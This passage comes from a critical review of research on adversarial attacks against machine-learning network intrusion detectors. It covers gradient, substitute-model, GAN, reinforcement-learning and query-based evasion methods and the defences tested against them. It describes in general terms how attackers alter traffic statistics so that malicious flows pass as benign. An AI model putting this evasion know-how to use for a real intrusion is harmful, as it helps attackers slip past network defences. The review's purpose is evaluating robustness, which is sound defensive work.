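Altering more features sometimes made FGSM less successful. For one slow denial-of-service attack, changing all 76 features succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when changing only the 61 forward, backward and flow-based features. This could not happen with a detector that simply added up weighted features, because changing each extra feature would help or do nothing. FGSM's single step probably overshot on a curved surface, so its failures are weak evidence that a flow is safe.

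*Untargeted White-box Adversarial Attack with Heuristic Defence Methods* (Roshan, Zafar and Haque, 2023) tests four of the methods against one network with four hidden layers. It uses a roughly balanced sample of CIC-IDS2017 and reports benign and malicious flows separately, so its counts give true detection rates.

| Attack | Malicious flows flagged (of 47,667) | Detection rate | Benign flows flagged (of 43,193) |
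|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47,545 | 99.7% | 1,207 |
| FGSM | 12,313 | 25.8% | 3,182 |
| PGD | 11,701 | 24.5% | 3,273 |
| C&W | 14,089 | 29.6% | 1,182 |
| JSMA | 18,355 | 38.5% | 1,051 |

FGSM and PGD had a perturbation budget of only 0.003, yet roughly three quarters of the attacks the detector used to catch now passed as benign. The ranking of the methods is less trustworthy, because Roshan and colleagues report a PGD step size of 10, more than 3,000 times the budget. With steps that large, almost every feature would be clipped to its limit at every step. PGD would then amount to repeated FGSM, which may be why it did hardly any better than FGSM.

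C&W should have done even better because it has no fixed limit on how much it can change the input, but Roshan and colleagues allowed it only ten iterations per search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a widely used critique of defences for image classifiers, advises researchers to improve any attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time when it is allowed to change the input enough. By that standard, the 29.6% detection rate is probably due more to the search ending early than to the strength of the detector.

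### Whether network constraints protect a detector

The features of a flow limit one another in ways that pixels do not. A single flow can't use two transport protocols, for example, and a round-trip time can't be negative. Sheatsley and colleagues expected these constraints to protect detectors and tested this in 2022 by comparing detectors trained on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 with classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs.

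AJSMA is an adaptive version of JSMA, which Flood and colleagues later compared with a crude substitution of benign values. Ordinary JSMA either raises every feature it changes or lowers every one, but AJSMA chooses the better direction for each feature. It also enforces rules extracted from the training data, under which a feature can be used with a transport protocol only if the two appear together in at least one training flow. On NSL-KDD, this allows 112 features for TCP but only 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP, the protocol used by "ping". If the attack changes a UDP flow's service to FTP, which runs over TCP, the algorithm also switches the protocol to TCP and sets to zero every feature not allowed for TCP.

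The constraints barely hindered the attack. AJSMA succeeded on 99% to 100% of the malicious flows it attacked in NSL-KDD and 100% in UNSW-NB15, compared with 99% to 100% for digits and 94% to 99% for traffic signs. In one NSL-KDD run, it changed an average of about four of the network's 123 inputs.

Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that network constraints do not appear to add robustness. Their evidence supports this for the rules they tested, which have the form

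$$x_k \Rightarrow (x_1\in Y_1)\wedge(x_2\in Y_2)\wedge\dots\wedge(x_n\in Y_n)$$

where $k$ is a protocol and $Y_i$ is the set of values that feature $i$ may take under it. Each feature has its own list of permitted values, so the rules can't require, say, that the mean packet size lie between the smallest and the largest. They also let the attack switch a flow from UDP to TCP, which may destroy the intrusion the attacker wanted to hide.

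The detectors were also weak before any attack. The NSL-KDD networks were about 77% accurate, and in the run just mentioned, the detector missed 2,532 of 6,416 malicious flows. AJSMA repeatedly set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised the number of accessed files, because both were strongly associated with benign flows in the training data.

Sheatsley and colleagues exploited these shortcuts by counting which changes AJSMA made most often and applying the top few to every flow as one fixed pattern. A pattern of six changes fooled the NSL-KDD networks every time, and one of nine fooled the UNSW-NB15 networks 88% to 100% of the time. Similar patterns, altering about the same proportion of inputs, fooled the image classifiers only 24% to 44% of the time. An attacker with the model could therefore prepare one pattern in advance and reuse it.

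In a final experiment, they withheld random sets of NSL-KDD features from the attacker and generated 17.7 million adversarial examples. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 original features, and was still just under 50% with five. This partly answers the objection that some features must stay fixed for an intrusion to work. But a real intruder doesn't control a random set of features, and the ones they do control might be the least useful for evading detection.

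### Depth, features and activation functions

Most of these experiments attack only one or two networks, so they can't show whether a different design would have resisted the attacks. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a larger successor to CIC-IDS2017. They varied the number of hidden layers from one to five, the number of inputs from 12 to 123, and the activation function, which is the non-linear function in each layer. They also tried dropout, which switches off random units during training. They then attacked each network with FGSM, BIM and PGD at several perturbation budgets.

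All three of elShehaby and Matrawy's attack methods succeeded more often, on average, against deeper networks. Dropout made little difference. The number of inputs had a less regular effect. At budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, networks with 12 inputs were easier to fool than those with 30, and beyond 30 the success rate climbed steeply. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that when a detector depends on only a few features, any change to them disturbs an important one. Even on unaltered traffic, the 12-input networks missed about 4% to 5% of attacks, while the 30-input ones missed around 0.1%.

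Part of the benefit of fewer inputs comes from how the budget is defined. An L-infinity budget of 0.5 allows an L2 distance of about 2.7 across 30 inputs and 5.5 across 123, so the attacker can move roughly twice as far against the 123-input network. That may represent the risk fairly if attackers can manipulate the extra features. However, some of the 123 inputs are yes-or-no columns for a geographic region or an application protocol, which no attacker could change by half a unit.

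elShehaby and Matrawy recommend one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. At a budget of 0.5, the attacks fooled this network less than 30% of the time. They fooled deeper ReLU networks with all the features more than half the time, even though those networks had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples. With two other activation functions, tanh and ELU, the deep networks failed almost completely.

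This comparison changes depth, inputs and training method together. It shows that the small network beat those particular large ones, but it doesn't show that architecture can replace adversarial training. Testing that would require an adversarially trained version of the small network. As in Mohammadian and colleagues' experiment, the success rate counts any wrong label as a success.

The advantage of ReLU is the most doubtful part of the recommendation. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute it to gradient masking, because ReLU's derivative is zero for negative inputs and so gives the attack no direction to follow. If they are right, switching to ReLU may not reduce the number of adversarial examples, but only make them harder to find with gradients. They ran no gradient-free attack that could test this. ReLU also does not reliably protect against gradient-based attacks, since the networks that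 Sheatsley et al., Mohammadian et al. and Roshan et al. defeated all used it.

### Comparing architectures on device traffic

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of classifier on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.23 million flows from internet-connected devices. Its "CNN" has six fully connected layers and no convolutions, so it is a multilayer perceptron. Its LSTM, a network meant for sequences, receives each flow as a sequence of length one. We can therefore learn little from the results about convolution or memory. The table gives accuracy over all flows, including benign ones.

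| Attack | Budget | "CNN" | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

Raj and colleagues recommend the "CNN", but it is clearly better only at the smallest budget. At budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, the LSTM is slightly better against both attacks. Their PGD starts from the unaltered flow, so it is actually BIM, and it does more damage than FGSM to both networks at every budget.

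A random forest has no gradient, so Raj and colleagues attacked theirs with adversarial examples transferred from the "CNN". The forest's accuracy settles at about 27% whatever the budget, and 26.9% of the test flows are benign. A forest that labelled every flow benign would have the same accuracy, and nearly every attack would evade it, but Raj and colleagues describe their forest as failing on benign traffic too. They blame the sharp thresholds in decision trees. Another possible cause is the flow identifiers and timestamps they left among the 30 features. If the forest learned when each attack took place, a small shift in the timestamp could make it fail. This would also explain its near-perfect original accuracy.

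The damage varied with the type of intrusion. Brute-force password attacks stayed fairly easy to detect, while network scans became much harder to recognise. To explain this, Raj and colleagues cite a score called CLEVER, which in its usual form estimates the smallest change that would cause a misclassification, but the formula they give is the average distance between flows of the same class. That measures how spread out a class is, not how close its flows are to the detector's threshold, so it can't explain why scans were more vulnerable.

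### When the gradient is uninformative

Raj and colleagues write that models that withstand white-box attacks "will necessarily resist weaker black-box variants". This is true if no adversarial example exists within the budget, because a black-box attacker with the same budget can only choose from the same altered flows. But an experiment usually shows only that FGSM or PGD did not find an adversarial example.

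*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) defines gradient masking as anything in a defence, intended or not, that makes a model's gradients less useful. Possible causes include operations without a derivative, numerical errors and randomness at test time. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) identifies another possible cause in label smoothing, a common training technique that replaces labels of exactly 0 or 1 with softer values. Many developers use it without considering attackers.

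For example, multiplying the invented detector's weights and bias by 1,000 changes no labels, because $z$ keeps its sign for every flow. But $z$ for the malicious flow rises to 1,100, where the score is so close to 1 that its slope is less than $10^{-470}$, which a computer stores as zero. FGSM multiplies its step by the sign of the slope, which is also zero, and leaves the flow unchanged. The detector would therefore appear perfectly robust in a white-box test with FGSM.

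The flow that evaded the original detector, $(0.4, 0.5, 0.6)$, still passes, and random changes still succeed in two cases out of eight. C&W would also succeed, because it uses the raw score $z$, whose gradient has not vanished. An attacker with the model can also run every black-box method on it, so a white-box attacker who chooses the right algorithm does at least as well as a black-box attacker. Raj and colleagues' claim therefore holds when comparing what attackers know, but not when comparing individual algorithms.

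Researchers can look for signs of masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several:

- a single-step attack beats an iterative one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) applies the second test by comparing FGSM and PGD, which use the true gradient, with SPSA, which estimates it. On a network without gradient masking, the attacks that use the true gradient should be more effective.

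Iterative attacks generally beat FGSM in both 2026 studies, and larger budgets did more damage to the neural networks. Both results would be expected if gradients were not masked. However, neither study ran a query attack or random search against its networks, the comparison most likely to expose masking. This gap matters most for elShehaby and Matrawy, who explain ReLU's advantage by saying that gradients fail.

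A successful white-box attack also does not show what an outsider could do. To reproduce one, an outsider would need the detector's weights, its list of features and the constants that scale them. elShehaby and Matrawy call their assumptions intentionally generous. Small errors in the attacker's knowledge can also make an attack fail, as happened with the substitute attack in the previous section.

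## Experiments with a substitute for the detector

An attacker who has no copy of the detector can train a substitute and run the previous section's gradient methods on it. The attacker collects and labels flows that resemble the target's training data, trains the substitute on them, changes each malicious flow until the substitute classifies it as benign, and tries the altered flow on the target. Published success rates for this last step range from almost zero to almost 100%. Much of the difference comes from how much the experimenters let the substitute and the target have in common.

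### Why a change transfers

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived an approximate formula for the damage a substitute attack can do. Let $\nabla_x\ell$ be the gradient of the target's loss, which is its error on a flow $x$. If the attacker moves the flow a distance $\epsilon$ (in the L2 norm) along the substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

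$$\Delta\ell \approx \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2\,\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If they point the same way, $\cos\theta$ is 1 and the attack works as well as one computed on the target. If they are at right angles, it achieves nothing, and at wider angles it makes the flow look more malicious.

The invented detector from earlier has weights $(-1,-2,5)$ and its substitute has weights $(-1,1,4)$, so the cosine between them is 0.82. With an L2 budget, the substitute attack would therefore lower the detector's total $z$ by 82% as much as the true gradient would, even though the substitute's weight for packet size has the wrong sign. The sign-based attack in the earlier example was only half as effective as it would have been with the true gradient, because it changed packet size as much as packet rate, which matters more.

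The size of the gradient, $\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2$, depends only on the target. A target with a steep loss is easier to fool with attacks built on any substitute. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, flattens the loss and makes a model harder to fool. This comparison works only between models of the same type.

Regularising the substitute helps the attacker. In tests on handwritten digits, simpler substitutes generally transferred better than complex ones. A complex model's loss has bumps that depend on the particular training sample, so a change that exploits one of them may have no effect on the target. The substitute and the target were trained on separate images, and the attacker never queried the target. Even so, substitutes trained on a fifth of the available data did about as well as those trained on all of it. Tests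 on Android malware supported the main findings. Neither set of tests involved network traffic, and both assumed that the attacker knew the target's features.

The same experiments may explain why studies disagree about how robust decision trees are. Attacks that slightly changed almost every pixel easily fooled random forests, because they were likely to push at least one value across a threshold in every tree. One tree separated eights from nines by whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests were much more robust on the malware data, where the attack changed only a few features. Studies of intrusion detectors fit this pattern. Raj and colleagues' forest performed far worse when every feature shifted slightly, while the attack that Flood and colleagues examined changed few features and rarely fooled a decision tree.

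Zhang and colleagues attribute transfer between models to the features they share. They call a feature "non-robust" if it contributes a lot to a model's predictions and a small change to it can flip the result. One example is the total time between packets sent in the forward direction. Malicious flows in their data all fell within one narrow range of this feature, while benign flows were spread across the whole scale, so a small change could make a malicious flow look benign. Their attack almost stopped working when they removed the non-robust features, but models trained only on those features were still highly accurate.

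They also measured how far the non-robust features of two models overlapped, dividing the number of shared features by the number found in either model. When a neural detector called AlertNet served as the substitute, the attack succeeded 35% of the time against a target with an overlap of 0.42 and 92% of the time against one with an overlap of 0.5. Such a large increase in success for such a small increase in overlap suggests that something else also matters, and they compared only five models. If overlap does help attacks transfer, this is a problem for benchmarks, because some public datasets contain features that almost reveal the correct label, as Flood and colleagues showed. Two models trained on the same dataset will probably both rely on those features, and so share a weakness that models trained on data from different networks might not share.

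### Substitutes that learn from the target's answers

The most direct way to make a substitute resemble the target is to train it on the labels the target assigns. Qiu and colleagues (2020) did this in an attack on Kitsune, the autoencoder-based detector. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack first replicates the target model, then uses saliency maps, which rank features by their influence on the result, to choose which features to change.

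Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of this attack as a baseline, with a multilayer perceptron as the substitute. On botnet traffic from the Kitsune dataset, it fooled a multilayer perceptron 90.0% of the time but Kitsune's own model, a group of autoencoders, only 1.2% of the time. This is weak evidence against the original attack, because a perceptron is a poor substitute for a group of autoencoders, but it shows how much the method depends on the substitute.

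*IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) trains a GAN whose discriminator learns the target detector's labels and so guides the generator. The generator takes a malicious flow and nine random numbers and produces an altered flow. Training lasts for 100 passes, with fresh labels from the detector throughout, so a real attacker would need to see a very large number of the detector's decisions.

Lin and colleagues tested seven kinds of detector on NSL-KDD. Each detector trained on one half of the training records and the attacker used the other half, with the same 41 features. The researchers kept each intrusion's "functional" features fixed so that it would remain an intrusion. They then repeated the test for denial-of-service attacks with 12 more features fixed. The table gives the detection rates for denial-of-service attacks.

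| Detector | Unaltered | Functional features fixed | Twelve more fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 82.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.9% | 1.2% | 34.0% |
| Support vector machine | 82.4% | 0.0% | 25.7% |
| Random forest | 73.3% | 1.3% | 26.0% |
| Decision tree | 75.1% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.2% | 0.9% | 71.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

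The middle column shows the famous result, but it depends heavily on which features the attacker may change. When twelve more features were fixed, the perceptron still caught almost half of the attacks, and the nearest-neighbour detector's detection rate fell by only about six percentage points. The results for two rarer groups of intrusions, in which an outsider gains access or a user gains administrator rights, mean very little because the detectors caught only 0.6% to 12.7% of these before any alteration.

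It is also doubtful that the fixed features preserve the attack. For denial of service, IDSGAN keeps fixed the statistics on connections in the past two seconds but changes those on the last 100 connections, which Lin and colleagues describe as a mirror of the first set. During a flood, many of the same connections would count towards both. An altered row can therefore record a flood in one set of columns and a quiet network in the other, in which case IDSGAN has in effect erased part of the behaviour it is meant to preserve. Lin and colleagues changed only rows in the dataset and did not produce any traffic.

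### Substitutes that never contact the target

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, wanted to alter traffic instead of rows, without any feedback from the target. A row of statistics can't be converted back into packets, so they split the problem in two. First, a GAN finds a row close to the original malicious one that its discriminator accepts as benign. The discriminator learns from benign traffic that the attacker has collected, without the detector's labels, so the attack is model-agnostic under the working definitions.

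The second stage searches for real traffic that produces a similar row. It uses particle swarm optimisation, which adjusts a group of candidate solutions over repeated rounds. Each candidate is a version of the malicious traffic with different timing and some extra packets. In each round, it moves partly towards the best version it has found so far and partly towards the best found by any candidate. The best version is the one whose extracted statistics are closest to the GAN's row. The search limits how many packets it may add and how much it may slow the traffic.

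With full knowledge of the features, Han and colleagues achieved evasion rates above 97% against Kitsune on three of six kinds of malicious traffic, and above 70% on five. The GAN accounted for part of this, since evasion was usually 10% to 20% lower when the swarm aimed for ordinary benign rows instead, and more than 90% lower for one kind of traffic.

The attack evaded other detectors less often. On botnet traffic, the evasion rate was 99.4% against Kitsune's autoencoders but 45.2% against a multilayer perceptron that used the same packet statistics. The rate against the autoencoders fell to 38.9% when they used flow statistics from CICFlowMeter instead. With the packet statistics, the perceptron was also harder to evade than a decision tree (60.4%) or logistic regression (54.7%), although Han and colleagues conclude from the botnet results that traditional methods are more robust than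 deep networks. The weakness seems specific to the combination of autoencoders and packet statistics rather than common to all neural networks.

ETA, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, uses a substitute that mixes several models. It gives more weight to the models that are hardest to fool, so that a change has to work against all of them, and it changes only the non-robust features. After each step, it recalculates any statistic that depends on others, such as an average. The table compares ETA with the saliency baseline on the same botnet traffic from the Kitsune dataset.

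| Target | Saliency attack from one perceptron | ETA |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| Random forest | 0.0% | 62.8% |
| XGBoost | 7.4% | 59.4% |
| Kitsune's autoencoders | 1.2% | 69.7% |

ETA has slightly less success against the perceptron in exchange for much more against every other model. Its success depends heavily on the mixture of substitutes. When ETA used only a perceptron as its substitute, it fooled XGBoost 0.6% and 3.4% of the time on two parts of CIC-IDS2017. XGBoost is an ensemble of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Choosing non-robust features also improved transfer from a mixed substitute by about 30% on average.

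Zhang and colleagues also built a laboratory network of 12 servers and gave the attacker 10% of the data and half of the features. The attack reduced detection rates for four kinds of intrusion from 92–98% to 5–16%. They call this a real environment, but only the captured traffic was real, since ETA changes feature rows under constraints and does not directly modify packets. They acknowledge this limitation.

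### An agent trained in advance

Gradient attacks usually need a model in memory and a new calculation for every flow. In *The Role of Learning in Attacking Intrusion Detection Systems*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel (2026) avoid both by training a small reinforcement-learning agent against a substitute in advance, then using the agent alone. A trained generator such as IDSGAN's has the same advantage, but this agent is light enough to run on a cheap device in a botnet, and training it requires only the substitute's labels.

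The agent reads statistics on the traffic that its own side sends and can increase three of them: bytes, packets and duration. It can't reduce anything, which is meant to keep the intrusion intact. It makes ten small changes to each flow, up to a total of 100 kilobytes, 100 packets and 100 seconds. If $\Delta_i$ is the increase in statistic $i$ and $B_i$ is its total budget, the reward after each change is

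$$R=\begin{cases}1-\max_i(\Delta_i/B_i) & \text{if the substitute's label is benign}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent has added 20 kilobytes, 10 packets and 50 seconds. The largest share it has used of any budget is then one half, so it receives a reward of 0.5 if the substitute labels the flow benign and 0 otherwise. Over 500,000 training steps, the agent learns which increases tend to work for which flows. Training took between about half an hour and two and a half hours on a single processor, depending on the learning algorithm.

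Domico and colleagues tested agents on 16 combinations of four datasets and four classifiers: logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron, a random forest and XGBoost. They tried four standard learning algorithms, including PPO and SAC. They measured costs in a white-box setting, where the agent trained against the target itself.

| Attack | Memory | Time per flow | Kilobytes added | Delay added | Success rate |
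|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (PPO) | 0.5 MB | 5.7 ms | 24.6 | 27.9 s | 47.9% |
| Agent (SAC) | 1.3 MB | 12.4 ms | 13.4 | 18.6 s | 48.9% |
| PGD | 14.1 MB | 82.9 ms | 25.1 | 33.6 s | 58.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 14.3 MB | 368 ms | 4.0 | 3.3 s | 54.6% |
| Fuzzing (brute force) | 14.5 MB | 709 ms | 31.0 | 33.5 s | 58.7% |

The paper's abstract reports the 48.9% success rate and the 5.72 milliseconds together, but they belong to different agents. The PPO agent produced about 12 times as many successful flows per second as PGD, which is an advantage on a compromised router. On an ordinary computer, an attacker could easily wait the 83 milliseconds PGD takes and would succeed more often. HopSkipJump also succeeded more often than the PPO agent while adding about a sixth as many bytes and an eighth as much delay, which would matter to any intrusion that depends on speed.

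The average success rate was 71% against the perceptron and 16% against XGBoost. Domico and colleagues suggest that a neural network's smooth gradients give the agent more informative rewards. The reward formula doesn't support this, because the reward is zero until the label changes, however close the flow is to the boundary. The random forest has no smooth gradient either, yet the best agents evaded it as often as they evaded the perceptron. The difference may instead be that some detectors were weak before the attack. The two tree ensembles were the most accurate classifiers before any attack, and the definition of success does not clearly exclude malicious flows that the detector had already missed.

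The effect of larger budgets also depended on the kind of intrusion. Larger budgets raised the success rate by an average of 18% for denial of service, password attacks and a small group of other network attacks, where extra bytes and packets can disguise an unusual volume of traffic. They had little effect on the success rate for malware communications. Domico and colleagues attribute this to ports, protocol flags and the other side's replies, which the agent cannot change.

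### When the substitute and the target differ

All of these attackers lack the target's parameters, but most of them share something else with it.

| Study | Traffic for the attacker's training | Labels from the target | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Other half of the same training set | Yes | Same 41 |
| Han and colleagues | Different benign traffic from the same datasets | No | From none to all of the target's |
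| Zhang and colleagues | Part of the target's training data | No | All in the main tests |
| Domico and colleagues | Separate part of the same dataset, or another dataset | Yes, in the general procedure | Same set |

Training the substitute and the target on separate records from one dataset doesn't make them independent. Both sets of records usually contain the same intrusions, launched with the same tools on the same small network, and the same program computed their statistics. The substitute therefore learns the target's shortcuts as well as anything it learns about intrusions, so their gradients align more closely than an outside attacker could expect.

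Han and colleagues give the clearest measurement of how much an attacker gains by using the same features as the detector. They repeated their attack on Kitsune with attackers who knew none, half or all of its features. Attackers who did not know all the features used other common statistics in place of the missing ones. The table gives evasion rates.

| Malicious traffic | None known | Half known | All known |
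|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 83.5% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Fuzzing | 82.7% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| SSDP flood | 53.2% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| Port scan | 35.6% | 72.7% | 97.7% |
| Password guessing | 49.5% | 52.4% | 71.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 33.1% | 41.2% | 55.9% |

The average falls from 84% to 56% when the attacker knows none of the features. Han and colleagues emphasise a more lenient measure, the fall in the detector's malicious score. They report that not knowing the features reduces this measure by less than 20%, but their own figures show a loss of 28 points for port scans. The measure is also less useful to an intruder, because a flow with a lower score still raises an alert if it stays above the threshold.

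Zhang and colleagues report that ETA still works well when the attacker knows more than 40% of the features, and that 1% of the training data is enough for a high success rate. In the test with limited data, however, the substitute was the same kind of model as the target and was trained on a small sample of the target's own training set. The test shows that an attacker may not need much data, but it does not show that data from another network would work.

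Domico and colleagues tested data from other networks. They varied whether the attacker knew the type of model and whether they had traffic from the target's network.

| Attacker's position | Knows the model | Has the network's traffic | Average drop in success | Highest success reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes | – | 92% |
| Traffic only | No | Yes | 19% | 77% |
| Model only | Yes | No | 21% | 71% |
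| Black-box | No | No | 25% | 64% |

Lacking both kinds of knowledge hurt the attacker only slightly more than lacking one. Some of what the agents learn must therefore be fairly general, such as how much extra volume makes a flow look ordinary. But Domico and colleagues took the best result over whatever the attacker knew and the average over whatever the attacker didn't, so some of the white-box advantage comes from picking the best of several agents.

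The black-box attacker may also have been given the target detector's labels for the substitute's training data, which an outsider would have to obtain by watching the detector's decisions. The general procedure uses these labels, and Domico and colleagues mention no exception for the black-box setting. All four settings also used the same features, so the results in the table don't include the kind of loss that Han and colleagues measured.

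More traffic from the target's network helped the agents, but with diminishing returns. White-box agents succeeded 51% of the time on average with a million flows and 44% with 100,000. On one dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, agents that had between 1,000 and 10,000 flows did better when they trained against other models than against the target. Demontis and colleagues observed something similar in attacks on training data, and attributed it to smoother substitutes that help the search avoid poor local solutions. Domico and colleagues tuned their substitutes for accuracy, so this kind of attack may be able to succeed more often than it did in their experiments.

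## Experiments that only query the detector

A substitute attack can fail when the substitute and the target classify flows differently. An attacker who can submit flows to the target and see how it classifies them doesn't need a substitute, because the results show which changes evade detection. But this can take tens of thousands of queries for a single flow.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

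Zeroth-order optimisation searches for a better input using only a function's values, never its derivatives. If $f(x)$ is the detector's score for a flow $x$, the attacker estimates the slope for feature $i$ with a finite difference:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ changes only feature $i$. For the invented detector, the six queries described earlier ($h=0.1$) give estimated slopes of $-0.19$, $-0.37$ and $0.93$ for duration, packet size and packet rate. The true slopes are $-0.19$, $-0.37$ and $0.94$. The attacker can then run PGD or a similar method with these estimates in place of the gradient. A much smaller step would not help if the detector rounds its scores. Changing duration by $h=0.001$ moves the score by only about 0.0002, which is lost when the score is rounded to two decimal places.

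An attack that uses two queries per feature at each step needs $2nT$ queries to alter $n$ features over $T$ steps. With 100 steps, that is 4,400 queries per flow for 22 features and 15,400 for 77. ZOO (2017), the best-known attack of this kind, estimates the slopes of only a few features at a time, so each step takes fewer queries but the attack needs more steps.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) instead change all the features at once in $m$ random directions $u_j$, and average the results:

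$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[f(x+\sigma u_j)-f(x-\sigma u_j)\right]u_j$$

The attacker can choose any $m$, but a small $m$ gives a poor estimate. If the score is nearly linear over the step $\sigma$ and the directions follow a standard normal distribution, the expected squared error is $(n+1)/m$ times the squared length of the gradient. The attacker must therefore raise $m$ in proportion to the number of features to keep the same accuracy.

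### Searching with labels alone

Decision-based attacks see only the label, so they work at the boundary where it flips.

An attacker can find the boundary by starting from a flow that already passes. For the invented detector, suppose this flow is the average harmless one, $(0.5, 0.6, 0.3)$. The attacker tests points on the line from the malicious flow to the harmless one. The detector labels the halfway point "benign", the point a quarter of the way along "attack", the point at three eighths "benign" and the point at five sixteenths "attack". After these four queries, the attacker knows that the boundary lies between 31% and 38% of the way along (it is at 32%).

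The Boundary Attack, described earlier, then moves towards the malicious flow in small random steps, most of which teach the attacker little. HopSkipJump uses them better. From a point $x_b$ on the boundary, it tries $B$ small random changes and records $\phi_j=1$ for each one that passes and $-1$ for each one that the detector flags. The average

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\phi_j u_j$$

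points roughly into the benign region at right angles to the boundary. HopSkipJump moves in that direction, searches back towards the malicious flow for a closer boundary point, and repeats. It needs no gradient, so it also works on decision trees.

In the example, the first search finds a flow that passes the detector at an L2 distance of about 0.21 from the original, and the smallest possible distance is 0.20. The later queries only reduce this distance. An intruder only needs the change to be small enough that the flow is still an intrusion, so the last few thousand queries may be of little use.

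### Tiki-Taka: five attacks on three neural detectors

Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, compared five query attacks on neural detectors. They published a first version in 2020 and named their framework Tiki-Taka, after a football tactic of quick, short passes. Besides NES, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, they used two other methods:

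- Pointwise adds random noise until the label flips, then resets each feature to its original value if the flow still passes without that change.
- Opt-Attack measures how far the boundary lies in a given direction and uses zeroth-order optimisation to find the direction in which it is nearest.

The detectors were a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and a network that combined convolutional and LSTM layers. All three used 65 features from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and were about 98.7% accurate. The attacker saw only whether a flow passed and could change 22 features by at most 20% each. The changes also had to keep some statistics consistent. For example, the mean gap between packets had to stay between the smallest and largest gaps. The table gives the success rates on 50,000 malicious flows for detectors that only separate benign traffic from attacks, and the average number of queries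 per successful attempt.

| Attack | Perceptron | Convolutional | Convolutional with LSTM | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 35.7% | 21.9% | 35.2% | 357 |
| Opt-Attack | 34.1% | 20.7% | 23.6% | 9,496 |
| HopSkipJump | 35.7% | 20.1% | 35.7% | 54,093 |
| Boundary Attack | 35.6% | 20.1% | 35.0% | 29,793 |
| NES | 27.7% | 16.1% | 6.3% | 94,905 |

Pointwise, the simplest method, matched or nearly matched HopSkipJump with less than a hundredth of the queries. It also changed the features least, by 0.44% on average compared with about 3% for the others.

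The paper's abstract attributes the 35.7% to changes in "time-based features", but six of the 22 features are counts of bytes or packets, and the attacks relied on them most. The average number of packets sent per sub-flow (a section of a flow) changed by 11.5%, while the eight statistics on active and idle time changed by 0.03% or less. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an attacker could evade these detectors by changing only the timing of traffic.

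Some of the successes were not evasions either, because the detector had already misclassified the original flow. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras found that this explained most of the flows that still got through after they added their defences, which needed only a single query. Nearly all of these were probably "infiltration" traffic, which made up about a tenth of the sample and passed about 56% of the time. The infiltration flows that passed were therefore just under 6% of all flows, the same share that got through the defences. If the perceptron had missed those flows from the start, the evasion rate against it would be about 32%.

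The averages also hide large differences between intrusions. The Boundary Attack got 99% of one kind of slow denial-of-service attack past the perceptron but none of it past the convolutional network. For botnet flows, the rates were 40% and 0.7%. Almost no flows from Hulk, another denial-of-service tool, evaded any detector. No architecture was consistently the safest. The convolutional network was the hardest to evade when it used two labels, but the easiest for most of the attacks when it used a separate label for each of the 14 intrusion types.

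### Three defences and what they stopped

The first defence lets a flow pass only if all three detectors label it benign. It reduced attack success rates to between 8.0% and 13.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered traffic. An attack has to fool all three models at once, and only 22% of the adversarial examples that fooled the perceptron also fooled the convolutional network.

The second is adversarial training, for which Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras generated about 3.5 million adversarial examples with FGSM and two iterative variants. Their chart shows that the average success rate for two-label detectors fell by 5.78 percentage points, to about 17%, although they write that it "drops to" 5.78%. The success rate of NES against the network with LSTM layers rose from 6.3% to 18.8%.

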